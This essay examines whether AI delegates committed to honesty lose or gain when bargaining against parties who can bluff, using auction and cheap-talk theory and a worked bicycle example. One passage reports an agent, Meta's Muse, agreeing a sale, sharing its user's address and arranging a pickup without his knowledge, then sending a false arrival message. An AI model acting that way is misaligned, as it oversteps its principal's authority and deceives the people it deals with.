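# Honest AI delegates in bargaining with people who can bluff

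## What is an honest AI delegate, and what is at stake when it bargains?

An honest AI delegate is a software agent, usually one that runs on a large language model, that bargains and closes deals for a person or firm under a commitment to honesty that the other side can verify. Such a commitment is hard to keep in bargaining because each party to a sale knows how far it would go before walking away, the other party does not, and each gets a better price if the other guesses wrong. A human buyer can promise to be truthful but can rarely prove it. A developer may be able to provide that proof for a software agent by fixing its conduct in advance and letting others inspect it. It remains an open question what happens when such an agent bargains with people, or other software, still free to misstate their position.

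The principal is the person or firm the agent bargains for, and the agent is the delegate. Principals usually limit what a delegate can agree to. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) describes sellers who cap discounts or set revenue targets and buyers who impose a spending limit. These limits can also change during a negotiation. In 30% of the situations in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for their owners, the principal tightens the limit at the third turn. An agent that then settles on the old terms has exceeded its authority.

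### The sale of a bicycle

For example, a buyer might be willing to pay at most $700 for a second-hand bicycle, while the seller would accept no less than $400. These limits are their reservation prices. The $300 difference is the surplus created by the sale. The price determines how they divide the surplus, but doesn't change its size. At $650, the buyer gains $50 and the seller gains $250; at $450, these gains are reversed. If they don't agree on a price, neither gains anything.

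An obvious way to divide the surplus is equally, at $550, and John Nash's theory of bargaining supports this. Nash proposed that a bargain should maximise the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have if the talks failed. For the bicycle that product is (700 − p) × (p − 400), where p is the price. At $500 it is 200 × 100, or 20,000. At $550 it is 150 × 150, or 22,500, which is the maximum. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) sets out four conditions that only Nash's rule meets. The rule wastes no available gain, treats parties in the same position equally, does not depend on the units used to measure gains, and gives the same answer if options the parties would not have picked are removed. In a simple sale it gives the midpoint between the two reservation prices. Because the rule assumes that both sides know both prices, it is a standard for judging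 bargains rather than a prediction of their outcomes.

Usually they do not. So suppose the bicycle's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1,000. Each side knows its own figure and only the range of the other's. (The cost is whatever the seller gives up by parting with the bicycle, so a seller who keeps it bears none.) In half of all meetings, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost and a sale makes sense. Two figures drawn at random from a range are on average a third of the range apart, so the surplus in those meetings averages about $333. Counting the meetings where no sale makes sense, the average is about $167. A pair that made every worthwhile sale and split the surplus equally would gain an average of about $83 each per meeting. These figures, like the others for the bicycle, are calculated from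 the assumptions and do not come from a study.

In half the meetings over the bicycle, no price suits both sides, so neither can assume that a deal is possible, and a party that overstates its case may lose a sale that both would have wanted. By contrast, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had language models haggle over rice, soap and tinned tuna, with prices drawn so that the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. Their agents could therefore assume that a deal was possible.

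### Why each side is tempted to misstate its limit

Suppose the buyer with the $700 limit meets a seller who reports the true cost and believes whatever the buyer reports, and the price is set midway between the two reports. If the buyer tells the truth, they trade whenever the seller's cost is below $700, which is 70% of the time. The cost in those cases averages $350, so the price averages $525 and the buyer and seller each gain an average of $175. Over all meetings, including those without a sale, each gains an average of $122.50.

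If the buyer instead claims that $500 is the limit, sales take place only 50% of the time, but the average price drops to $375 and the buyer keeps $325 on each sale. The buyer's average gain over all meetings rises by $40, to $162.50, while the seller's falls by $60, to $62.50. Together they lose an average of $20 per meeting, because sales no longer take place when the seller's cost is between $500 and $700, which the buyer has ruled out paying.

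The buyer therefore gains from lying, even after bearing its share of the losses from missed sales. The seller has the same reason to overstate its cost, and once each side expects this, neither has much reason to believe the other. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite which shows that the problem is general. When both sides have private information, no bargaining procedure that people would join willingly, and in which telling the truth is each side's best policy, can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes through. Bluffing moves money from one side to the other, but it also prevents some worthwhile sales, so a more honest way of bargaining could in principle leave both sides better off.

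### Three things that "honest" can mean

Suppose the seller asks the buyer's delegate, "What is the most you would pay?" A strategic bargainer, which says and offers whatever serves it best, true or false, might reply, "$500, and I'm seeing another bicycle this afternoon," when its limit is $700 and there is no other bicycle. An honest delegate would not say this, but its actual reply would depend on which commitment its principal or developer has in mind.

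The most modest commitment is never to assert a falsehood. A delegate that keeps it can't bluff about a second bicycle that doesn't exist, but it can decline to answer questions and offer less than its principal would pay. It could reply, "I don't give out my limit. I can offer $480." The seller then learns little more than that the buyer will pay at least $480.

A delegate can instead follow a policy of conditional disclosure, revealing its reservation price only to a counterpart that it has verified will do the same. It might say, "Show me that you have to give me your true figure, and I'll give you mine. Until then my offer is $480." When two such delegates meet, they reveal $700 and $400 and can settle at $550. If the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's value, they find out at once and end the negotiation. With everyone else, the delegate can bargain as a non-lying delegate would.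 Disclosure can also be partial. In one arm of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of how information affects markets of AI agents, a verifier confirms only that some mutually profitable price exists, and the exact figures stay hidden. For the bicycle, that alone would save the two sides from haggling in the half of cases where no deal is possible.

A truthful bidder goes further and always bids or asks its exact reservation price, whoever is on the other side. It answers "$700" and also offers $700. Economists sometimes call such a party a naive trader. Unless some rule places the final price between the bid and the ask, a seller can accept immediately and take the whole surplus. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, once an agent discloses its reservation price, the simulated counterparty offers exactly that price and refuses to move. This is a design choice, not a finding about how negotiators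 behave, and *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* describes it as harsher than the conduct of today's language models, which often fail to use such knowledge. Still, it fairly represents what a competent and unscrupulous opponent could do.

Most of the disagreement about whether bluffers exploit honest delegates comes from failing to distinguish these commitments. People who expect a bluffer to exploit an honest buyer are usually picturing the truthful bidder, and their fear is reasonable for that kind of delegate. Those who reply that many scrupulous negotiators do well are usually picturing a person who doesn't lie but opens low and keeps the limit private. Both can be right, and we can learn little about one kind of delegate from evidence about another.

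The modest commitment still has drawbacks. If the seller asks, "Have you had a better offer elsewhere?", a non-lying delegate with no other offer must either admit it or decline to answer, and a seller who knows that it never lies may draw conclusions from the silence. Other facts besides the reservation price are also worth guarding. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, if an agent reveals a deadline, a lack of alternatives or even just eagerness, the counterparty concedes at most half of the surplus.

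### Bluffs, shaded offers and true statements that mislead

The buyer who would pay $700 says nothing false by offering $480, though some people would call the offer dishonest. An offer is a proposal, not a description, and "I can offer $480" is true even if the buyer could also offer $600. Shading is offering less than one would pay, or asking more than one would accept, without asserting anything false. If the buyer says "I can't go above $500", however, they are bluffing, because they would pay more. A bluff is a false statement about one's reservation price, alternatives, deadlines or intentions, made to get a better deal.

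There is awkward ground between the two. "I saw one like it for $450 last week" may be accurate word for word and still mislead, if the other bicycle had a cracked frame. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give this kind of statement a place of its own on the five-point scale by which a language model, acting as judge, rates honesty in their experiments. Outright lies score 0 and misleading but technically true statements score 1. An agent that withholds information without lying scores 2, one that is open while still pursuing its own interest scores 3, and one that is fully helpful even at its own expense scores 4. A bare rule against falsehoods excludes only the bottom step. A delegate could keep to it scrupulously and spend its days on step 1, so a counterpart who hears that a delegate "never lies" should ask whether the rule covers misleading truths as well. (Developers' published honesty rules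 bear on this, as does the means of checking them.)

In practice, these distinctions quickly become hard to draw. In one negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, a seller that would accept $1.29 asks for $1.95 and calls this a fair price. Asking for $1.95 is only shading, however steep the price. Calling the price fair is misleading because it suggests that the margin is small, even though the seller states no figure that could later prove false.

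Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real bicycle sale from December 2025, when the AI company had its Claude models trade employees' belongings on their behalf. One buyer had asked for a delegate that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The delegate announced that it had up to $100 for the right bicycle. When the seller's delegate asked $75 for a worn folding model, it pleaded that it hadn't got much and proposed to "meet in the middle at $55". The seller's delegate suggested splitting the difference, and they closed at $65. The $55 was a shaded offer. The plea of poverty would have been close to a bluff if it hadn't so plainly been part of the act and if the delegate hadn't already mentioned the $100. The final price was the midpoint of the two opening positions, whereas Nash's equal split would be the midpoint of the reservation prices, which may differ. If the buyer's delegate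 had opened at $45 and the seller's had made the same suggestion, the price would have been $60. Where people settle by meeting halfway, either side can therefore get a better price by shading its offer, without saying anything false.

### Where delegates already bargain

Large firms already use AI delegates to buy. By July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI to negotiate binding supplier contracts at scale, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). In September, Meta released a consumer agent in the United States called Muse, which can negotiate for its user and pay with the user's card, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. A separate safety system is meant to stop and ask before anything consequential. In car buying, CarEdge sells automated negotiation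 with dealers. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, points out that a dealer that controls which prices it discloses, and through which channels, can keep a shopper at a disadvantage however capable the shopper's software is.

An early sale by Muse shows how far AI agents in use are from being delegates that a stranger could rely on. Late in September, Muse took over a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard from a user named Matt Robb. It agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. According to *让AI卖个70元的键盘*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer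 arrived, although Robb was out. The message was false, but it wasn't a bluff, since it won nobody a better price. A commitment never to assert falsehoods would still have ruled it out, and the buyer, who had driven half an hour, would have welcomed that.

The sums in such sales are small so far. In Project Deal, delegates for 69 employees struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human sign-off during the bargaining. One delegate sold a folding bicycle for $65, but in a parallel run a weaker model sold it for the same seller, to the same buyer, for $38. Across the experiment, people with weaker delegates did not notice that they were getting worse deals. If principals cannot see how much money a weaker delegate loses them, they will probably struggle to see how much an honest one loses or earns them, and their own experience will be a poor guide to deciding whether to choose an honest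 one.

That leaves three questions for theory and experiment. Who gains in a single deal when one side has committed to honesty and the other can bluff? Who gains across a population, where honest delegates sometimes meet bluffers and sometimes meet each other? And how does adoption change over time, if each principal who switches to an honest delegate changes what the next one can expect from switching? The answers may favor different choices, since an honest delegate that loses a little in every sale to a bluffer may still be its principal's better choice if it mostly meets other honest delegates.

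## What does honesty cost when the other side can bluff?

An honest party has the most to lose when a liar already knows how much it would concede. Suppose two parties agree to settle by a rule, such as Nash's, that turns their reported preferences into a deal. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, showed that a liar who knows the honest side's preferences can steer the rule to any deal that both sides would prefer to no deal.

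With the bicycle, the trick takes one line of arithmetic. The seller truthfully reports a cost of $400, the buyer would pay $700, and the rule sets the price midway between the two reports. A buyer who wants to pay $410 reports a limit of $420. To get any other price p, the buyer reports 2p − 400. The price can therefore fall as close to $400 as the buyer likes, and the buyer keeps nearly all of the $300 surplus. The seller sees what looks like a $20 surplus, split evenly, and has no reason to complain. In Armstrong's words, the honest side gains "epsilon more than the default point, while thinking you got a good deal". (Epsilon is a tiny amount, and the default point is what each side has if there is no deal.)

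For more complicated deals, the proof is that the liar can pick the deal it wants and report that every other admissible deal would leave it worse off than no deal. Only one admissible deal then remains, so the rule has to produce it.

When a bargain covers several things, the liar can even look generous. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) describes a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5. The woman wants only the apples, which she values at $10 each. If both are honest, she takes two apples, he takes everything else, and each gains $20. If she pretends to like all fruit equally, giving her the three apples and him the three oranges looks fair. She then gains $30 and he gains $15, which is half of what he thinks there is to share. The paper also compares lying with honesty for all 14,400 ways two people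 can rank five issues. When the liar knew the other side's ranking, lying never left the liar worse off than honesty.

These results hold only under strong assumptions. The liar must know the honest side's preferences, and the honest side must know nothing that would expose the lie. The honest side must also have agreed to accept whatever the rule gives it, so it can't hold out for more. If both sides lie this way, the buyer claims a limit just above $400, the seller claims a cost just below $700, and they usually end up with no deal.

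Which lies are possible also matters. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reviews the case in which everyone knows which outcomes each side prefers, and the parties can misstate only how much they dislike risk. Under Nash's rule, each side then does best to claim that it minds risk as little as possible. If they are dividing a single good, they split it equally, and the lying benefits neither of them.

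### When neither side knows the other's limit

Armstrong left open whether lying still benefits a liar who has to guess the other side's preferences. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) had already analysed what is now known as the double auction, a game that helps to answer this, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between them. Otherwise the seller keeps the bicycle. As before, the buyer's value V and the seller's cost C are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The payoffs below follow from these rules by the steps shown.

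If both sides bid truthfully, the buyer bids V and the seller asks C. They make every worthwhile sale at the midpoint price, and each side earns an average of $83.33 per meeting, as calculated earlier.

Now keep the seller truthful and let a strategic buyer know it. Suppose the buyer is thinking of raising its bid, b, by one dollar. The extra dollar wins the sale in one more meeting in a thousand, and that sale is worth V − b to the buyer. But the extra dollar also adds 50 cents to the price of every sale the buyer would have made anyway, and there are b of those in a thousand. The best bid balances the two:

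V − b = b/2, so b = 2V/3.

A buyer worth $700 bids $466.67. (The false claim of a $500 limit, which earned this buyer $162.50 a meeting in the earlier example, was close to the best possible. A claim of $466.67 would have earned $163.33.)

With this bid, the buyer purchases whenever C is below 2V/3, which happens with probability 2V/3,000. The seller's cost then averages V/3 and the price averages V/2, so the buyer keeps an average of V/2 per sale and the seller keeps V/6. Multiplying by the probability of a sale gives V²/3,000 for the buyer and V²/9,000 for the seller. Since V² averages 1,000,000/3, the buyer gains an average of $111.11 per meeting and the seller $37.04. A truthful buyer who meets a strategic seller also averages $37.04.

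If both sides are strategic, each has to allow for the other's shading. Chatterjee and Samuelson found a pair of offers that are best replies to each other:

buyer's bid = 2V/3 + $83.33
seller's ask = 2C/3 + $250.

To check the buyer's side, notice that the seller never asks less than $250. Raising the bid by a dollar therefore adds 50 cents only to the sales with asks between $250 and b. The balance becomes V − b = (b − 250)/2, which gives the bid above. The seller's reasoning is the mirror image. No bid exceeds $750, so a seller asking a balances a − C = (750 − a)/2, which gives the ask above. (A buyer worth less than $250, or a seller whose cost is above $750, has no prospect of a sale and can offer anything that doesn't lead to one.)

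The bid reaches the ask only when V exceeds C by at least $250. This happens in 28.1% of meetings, and the surplus in those meetings averages $500, so across all meetings the pair gains an average of $140.63, or $70.31 each. With a value of $700 and a cost of $400, they trade at $533.33. If the cost were $500, the buyer would bid $550 and the seller would ask $583.33, so they would not trade and would lose a $200 surplus.

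| Seller | Buyer | Meetings that end in a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidder | Truthful bidder | 50.0% | $83.33 | $83.33 | $166.67 |
| Truthful bidder | Strategic, and knows the seller is truthful | 33.3% | $37.04 | $111.11 | $148.15 |
| Strategic | Strategic | 28.1% | $70.31 | $70.31 | $140.63 |

The game has other equilibria, including some in which hardly anyone trades. But people typically come close to this one in the laboratory experiments reviewed in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023).

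The payoffs in the table make the choice of delegate a prisoner's dilemma. Each principal does better by sending a strategic delegate, whichever kind the other sends, but both would do better if both sent truthful ones. Against a truthful seller, a buyer gains $111.11 if strategic and $83.33 if truthful. Against a strategic seller, the buyer gains $70.31 if strategic and $37.04 if truthful. When both sides send strategic delegates, each gains $13.02 less than if both had sent truthful ones.

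Part of the truthful seller's loss comes from being recognised as truthful. A buyer who values the item at $700 bids $550 to a strategic seller but only $466.67 to a seller known to be truthful, because a truthful seller asks for less, so a low bid loses fewer sales. If the buyer mistook the truthful seller for a strategic one, the seller would average $52.08 per meeting. (A bid of b earns a truthful seller b²/4,000 on average, and $52.08 is the average of that amount over the equilibrium bids, with buyers who value the item below $250 bidding their value.) Proving its honesty therefore costs a truthful bidder another $15 per meeting.

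Mistakes in the other direction are expensive too. Suppose two strategic bargainers each take the other for a truthful bidder. The buyer bids 2V/3, the seller asks 2C/3 + $333.33, and they trade only when the surplus is at least $500, which happens in one meeting in eight. The surplus then averages $666.67, so each side gains only $41.67 per meeting. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, derives the same offers for people who expect the other side's offer to fall anywhere in the range with equal probability. (Crawford gives the equivalent of $41.67 as the pair's joint gain. It must be each side's share, since one sale of at least $500 in every eight meetings already comes to $62.50 per meeting.)

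Truthful bidders can even spoil deals between other people. Possajennikov and Saran consider a market in which sellers have a cost of 10 or 70 and buyers have a value of 30 or 90. If everyone is strategic, there is an equilibrium in which every worthwhile sale takes place. In it, buyers with a value of 30 bid 30, so they gain nothing when they trade with strategic sellers at that price. Once some sellers truthfully ask 10, these buyers do better by bidding less and profiting from the truthful sellers, and the equilibrium disappears. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how real people would respond.

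### Why no bargaining rule recovers the whole loss

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure, including the double auction, lets strategic parties make every worthwhile sale. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller whose limits are private, independent of each other, and spread without gaps over ranges that overlap. It also assumes that either side may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and that no outsider adds money.

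The theorem covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could privately ask both sides for their true limits, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and do it for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because a lie would only make the mediator choose that side's moves for the wrong limit. So if no procedure with truthful reports can achieve full efficiency, no procedure can.

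Suppose a procedure for selling the bicycle brought about every worthwhile sale. A buyer that values the bicycle at $600 would then buy it 60% of the time. A buyer that values it at $601 could pretend to value it at $600 and buy just as often on the same terms, gaining an extra dollar from each purchase. To keep that buyer truthful, the procedure must leave it at least 60 cents better off on average than the $600 buyer. These increases add up from zero, so a buyer that values the bicycle at V dollars must gain at least V²/2,000 dollars, which averages $166.67 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain an average of at least $166.67. But the sales create an average of only $166.67 per meeting, so an outsider would have to contribute at least that much again.

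Without the subsidy, the best possible procedure for the bicycle produces a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $250. The double auction already does this. Strategic parties who are free to walk away can therefore expect at most $140.63 between them under any rules, out of a possible $166.67. They miss 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the surplus, because the missed sales are those with the least to gain.

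The size of the loss depends on the example. Crawford points out that the double auction matches the best procedure here only because values and costs are evenly spread, and that it does worse for most other distributions. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade*, cite a case in which even the best procedure achieves no more than about 74% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the bicycle. They also proved that letting whichever side is better placed name a final price always secures at least 12% of the possible gains.

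The problem can disappear when there are gaps between each side's possible limits. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, scaled to the bicycle, the seller's cost is either $100 or $400 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $300. If the price is fixed at $200 and either side may refuse it, every worthwhile sale takes place.

A fixed price also protects truthful bidders, because neither side's report can change it. As Crawford notes, truthful bidding is then a best policy whatever the other side does. If someone posts a price of $500 for the bicycle, a sale takes place in a quarter of meetings and each side gains an average of $62.50. For a truthful seller, this is much better than the average of $37.04 from haggling with a strategic buyer. That buyer would gain an average of $111.11 from haggling, and so has a strong reason to insist on it.

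The designer of a bargaining procedure may also be a threat to truthful bidders. Saran (2011), in *Bilateral trading with naive traders*, showed that a designer can fund the missing subsidy by taking gains from those who always report truthfully, then use the money to get strategic parties to make more of their worthwhile sales. To maximize efficiency, the designer has to take everything the truthful bidders would have gained. An AI delegate that always reports truthfully would therefore need to guard against the marketplace's designer as well as the buyer.

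The theorem assumes that a party with one limit can always behave like a party with another, so it doesn't apply to a delegate that can't misstate its limit. Two truthful bidders collect the full $166.67, but each is vulnerable as soon as the other bids strategically.

### Shading without lying

But the strategic party in the double auction only shades its offers, which isn't lying, so a delegate that never lies may do the same. By making the equilibrium offers in every meeting, it can earn $70.31 against a strategic opponent, compared with $37.04 for a truthful bidder. In this game, then, a delegate loses about $33 by bidding truthfully but nothing by following a rule against asserting falsehoods.

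Such a delegate also loses nothing if the other side knows that it never lies. The truthful bidder does worse when recognised because a buyer who expects an unshaded ask can bid lower with less risk of losing the sale. A buyer who knows only that the delegate never lies has no reason to expect an unshaded ask, so it does best to bid as it would to any strategic seller. The buyer could infer a cost of $400 from the delegate's ask of $516.67, because a seller with that cost would ask that amount in equilibrium. But the buyer sees the ask only after making its own bid, and it could infer the same from a strategic seller's ask. When offers go back and forth, the delegate, like any other bargainer, has to be more careful about what its concessions reveal.

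In Armstrong's worst case, the honest party reveals its limit, believes whatever the liar reports, and accepts the resulting deal. Honesty requires only that its own reports be truthful. A delegate that doesn't lie can still keep its limit private, doubt what it hears, and turn down a bad offer. A liar who tries to buy the bicycle for $410 then has to guess whether $410 is enough.

The wording of a marketplace's questions can remove this protection. Possajennikov and Saran describe two versions of the double auction with identical payoffs. In one, the parties name prices. In the other, the buyer states a value and the seller a cost, and the price falls midway between them. If the item is worth $700 to the buyer, entering $550 is an ordinary offer in the first version and a lie in the second. A delegate that won't lie, when asked for "the most you would pay," must enter $700, refuse to take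 part, or find another marketplace. If it enters $700 while the other side enters whatever suits it, it earns the truthful bidder's $37.04.

The revelation principle suggests that a marketplace could remedy this by asking both sides for their true limits and doing the shading for them. The bicycle would sell only if V exceeded C by at least $250, at a price of (V + C + 500)/3. With a value of $700 and a cost of $400, the price is $533.33, the same as two strategic bargainers would reach. Each side does best to answer truthfully if it expects the other to do so. A non-lying delegate would then earn its $70.31 while answering every question in full, as long as the marketplace keeps the answers private and follows the formula.

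### What a non-lying delegate gives up

Most haggling involves talk as well as offers, and a rule against falsehoods does restrict what a delegate can say. The delegate can't invent a rival offer, a deadline or a limit. Suppose a strategic buyer falsely tells the seller that an equally good bicycle is available for r, and the seller believes it. The lie works like a final offer, because the seller must match r or lose the sale. Sellers with costs below r accept, so the buyer's expected gain is (V − r) × r/1,000. The best price to invent is half the buyer's value V, which earns the buyer V²/4,000, or $83.33 on average. That is $13 more than the buyer gets from shading alone. The seller's average gain falls from $70.31 to $41.67, and the pair now trades in only a quarter of meetings.

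A false deadline can work in the same way if it persuades the seller that there is no time for another round. A false limit can be worth more. If sellers believe that no bid will exceed some amount x, those with costs above x give up, and the others lower their asks to (2C + x)/3, by the same balancing as before with x in place of $750. The buyer then bids x and wins every remaining sale at an average price of 5x/6. The best lie is x = 3V/5, which earns the buyer an average of $100 per meeting, about $30 more than shading alone. So if every seller would believe the lie, a strategic buyer who refuses to tell it could give up a considerable sum, nearly as much as truthful bidding costs a truthful buyer.

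Sellers should learn to doubt claims of a rival offer, because any buyer can make one, and a buyer who is bluffing gains as much from it as a buyer who isn't. Suppose a seller with a cost of $400 hears that the buyer can get another bicycle for $450. Matching that price earns the seller $50. Holding out earns $133.33 if the buyer is bluffing and gives in at the usual $533.33, and nothing if the other bicycle is real. The seller should therefore hold out whenever the chance of a bluff is above 37.5%. If all sellers did this and buyers bluffed freely, the claims would lose their effect, and each side's average gain would return to $70.31. An honest delegate gives up nothing by declining to tell a lie that nobody would have believed, so its loss depends on how sceptical real people are, which is a question for experiments.

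A lie also has drawbacks that a single meeting doesn't show. Gratch and colleagues note that claims such as having had a much better offer from the last dealer can work, but often leave the other party feeling abused and can put future deals with that party at risk. A buyer whose bluff fails must also either resume bargaining and reveal that there was no other bicycle, or keep up the story and lose a deal it wanted.

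A negotiator can usually say something true instead of lying. The Kellogg School of Management advises negotiators that they need not reveal information and can answer an intrusive question by saying that, for strategic reasons, they aren't ready to discuss it. It suggests that they talk about their optimism and their opportunities instead of inventing an outside option, and make a series of smaller concessions instead of announcing a false final offer. A non-lying delegate could follow all of this advice. But a buyer who talks cheerfully of "opportunities" while having none comes close to what Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call paltering, the active use of true statements to give a false impression. They found paltering to be common in negotiations. A delegate that also avoids misleading truths would have to give up some of the same $13 or $30, again only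 where the other side would have been deceived.

Honest traders may also make others more honest. In *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication*, Saran (2012) added a round of talk before the double auction and assumed that some traders reveal their limits honestly and then bid them. The strategic traders misrepresented themselves less than they would have without these honest traders, and the market realised more of the possible gains. As Possajennikov and Saran explain it, a strategic buyer who claims too low a limit may scare off a truthful seller and lose a very good price. A delegate that doesn't lie but shades its offers is less attractive to trade with, so it would probably do less to keep the other side honest.

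## When does being believed make honesty pay?

A buyer's delegate that never lies loses at most about $13 per meeting by not inventing a rival bicycle, and at most about $30 by not inventing a limit. In return, sellers who know it is committed to honesty can believe what it says. This helps only if the delegate has something useful to say and sellers don't learn too much from what it leaves out.

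*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into two kinds. In cheap-talk models, speakers can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. In verifiable-disclosure models, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Cheap-talk models describe a strategic bargainer, and disclosure models describe a delegate that doesn't lie.

### Why a bluffer's true statements are worth little

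Cheap talk can be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company, Rayco, that must give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would enjoy the demanding job only when she is able, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing when she says she is able.

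In many cases, the speaker's and listener's interests partly conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker will then reveal only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the speaker can convey.

Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, Rayco sets her duties to match its best guess, and Sally wants that guess to be 10 points too high. She can't credibly give an exact number, because she would add 10, Rayco would subtract 10, and she would then add 20. But she can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30". Rayco would then guess 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If her ability is exactly 30, she wants a guess of 40, which is equally far from both. If it is lower she prefers 15, and if it is higher she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted the guess to be 25 points too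 high, the dividing line would fall to zero and Rayco would learn nothing.

A buyer facing a seller who names the price is like the Sally who always wants the better-paid job. However much the buyer values the bicycle, it wants the seller to think that value is low. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves that talk is useless in this situation. In its model, a buyer and a seller of a single good each have private information, and they exchange messages for any fixed number of rounds before the seller posts a price. Whatever each side can gain on average with this talk, it can also gain when the messages convey nothing.

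In one example, the buyer values an item at $100 (5% of the time), $50 (30%) or $10 (65%). The seller's cost is $40 (40% of the time) or zero (60%). Without talk, the seller always charges $50, which earns the seller an average of $11.90 and the buyer $2.50. Buyers who value the item at $10 never buy, even when it costs the seller nothing.

Suppose the buyer promises to say truthfully whether its value is $50. If the value is $50, the seller charges $50. Otherwise, the seller charges $100 when the cost is $40 and $10 when the cost is zero. They make every worthwhile sale, and both do better on average, with $15.60 for the seller and $2.70 for the buyer. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by keeping the promise, and breaking it gives the buyer a 60% chance of paying only $10, which is worth $24 on average. The seller can work this out, so it ignores what the buyer says and charges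 $50 as before.

Talk can help when buyers can discuss more than how much they would pay. In another of their examples, a dealer has a car that cost $30 and is equally likely to be red or blue. Half of the buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their favorite color and $46 for the other. The rest would pay $40 for their favorite color and nothing for the other. If buyers say nothing, the dealer charges $46. If a buyer names its favorite color, the dealer charges $40 when the car matches, to avoid losing the non-enthusiasts, and $46 when it doesn't. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from 50 cents to $2. An enthusiast who lied about its favorite color would pay less for a car in the wrong color but more for one in the right color, so its average gain would be $4 whether it lied or told the truth.

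Even when price is the only issue, talk can affect whether the two sides keep negotiating. In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) let both sides say whether they are keen before they enter a double auction. A party that sounds keen gets a worse price but is more likely to make a deal, which suits a buyer who values the item highly better than one with little to gain. The result is compatible with Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's theorem, because in a double auction each side makes an offer and has to guess what the other will do.

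Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found a similar trade-off in millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they would accept less for a quick sale. A patient seller has little reason to copy them. But buyers learn only that the seller is in a hurry and still have to guess the seller's lowest acceptable price.

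### How silence comes to mean bad news

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note that the buyer's promise in their first example would work if the buyer could guarantee to keep it. A non-lying delegate could give that guarantee. A buyer with a value of $50 couldn't say "my value isn't $50", so the seller would charge it $50 whether it admitted its value or stayed silent. A buyer with a value of $100 would choose to speak, because a 60% chance of saving $90 is worth $54, which is more than the $50 from staying silent. Both sides would then get the higher averages.

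The drawback is that listeners also draw conclusions from what an honest party doesn't say. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. For example, suppose used bicycles are worth $200, $400, $600 or $800 depending on their condition, and each value is equally common. Each seller has a mechanic's report, and buyers pay what they expect the bicycle to be worth. If every seller hides the report, buyers pay the average of $500. Sellers of $600 and $800 bicycles then do better by showing theirs. Buyers now know that a silent seller's bicycle is worth $200 or $400, so they pay $300, and sellers of $400 bicycles show their reports too. Only sellers of $200 bicycles stay silent, and buyers learn as much from their silence as they would from the report.

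Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom gives a general proof and credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman. A salesman never chooses a report that gives the buyer a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would, so the buyer's opinion is never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so if their opinion were too high for some products, it would have to be too low for others. Since it is never too low, it must be correct for all of them. The proof assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

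When a seller asks for a buyer's limit, the buyer benefits from showing that its value is low. Suppose the seller has no use for the bicycle, so its cost is zero, and it charges half of what it thinks the buyer would pay. If every buyer's delegate refuses to answer, the seller estimates $500 and charges $250. Buyers with values below $500 answer because they would then pay less. The remaining buyers' values average $750, so the seller charges them $375, and buyers with values up to $750 now answer as well. This continues until every buyer with a value below $1,000 prefers to answer. A buyer with a value of $900 would have paid $250 if everyone had stayed silent, but now pays $450.

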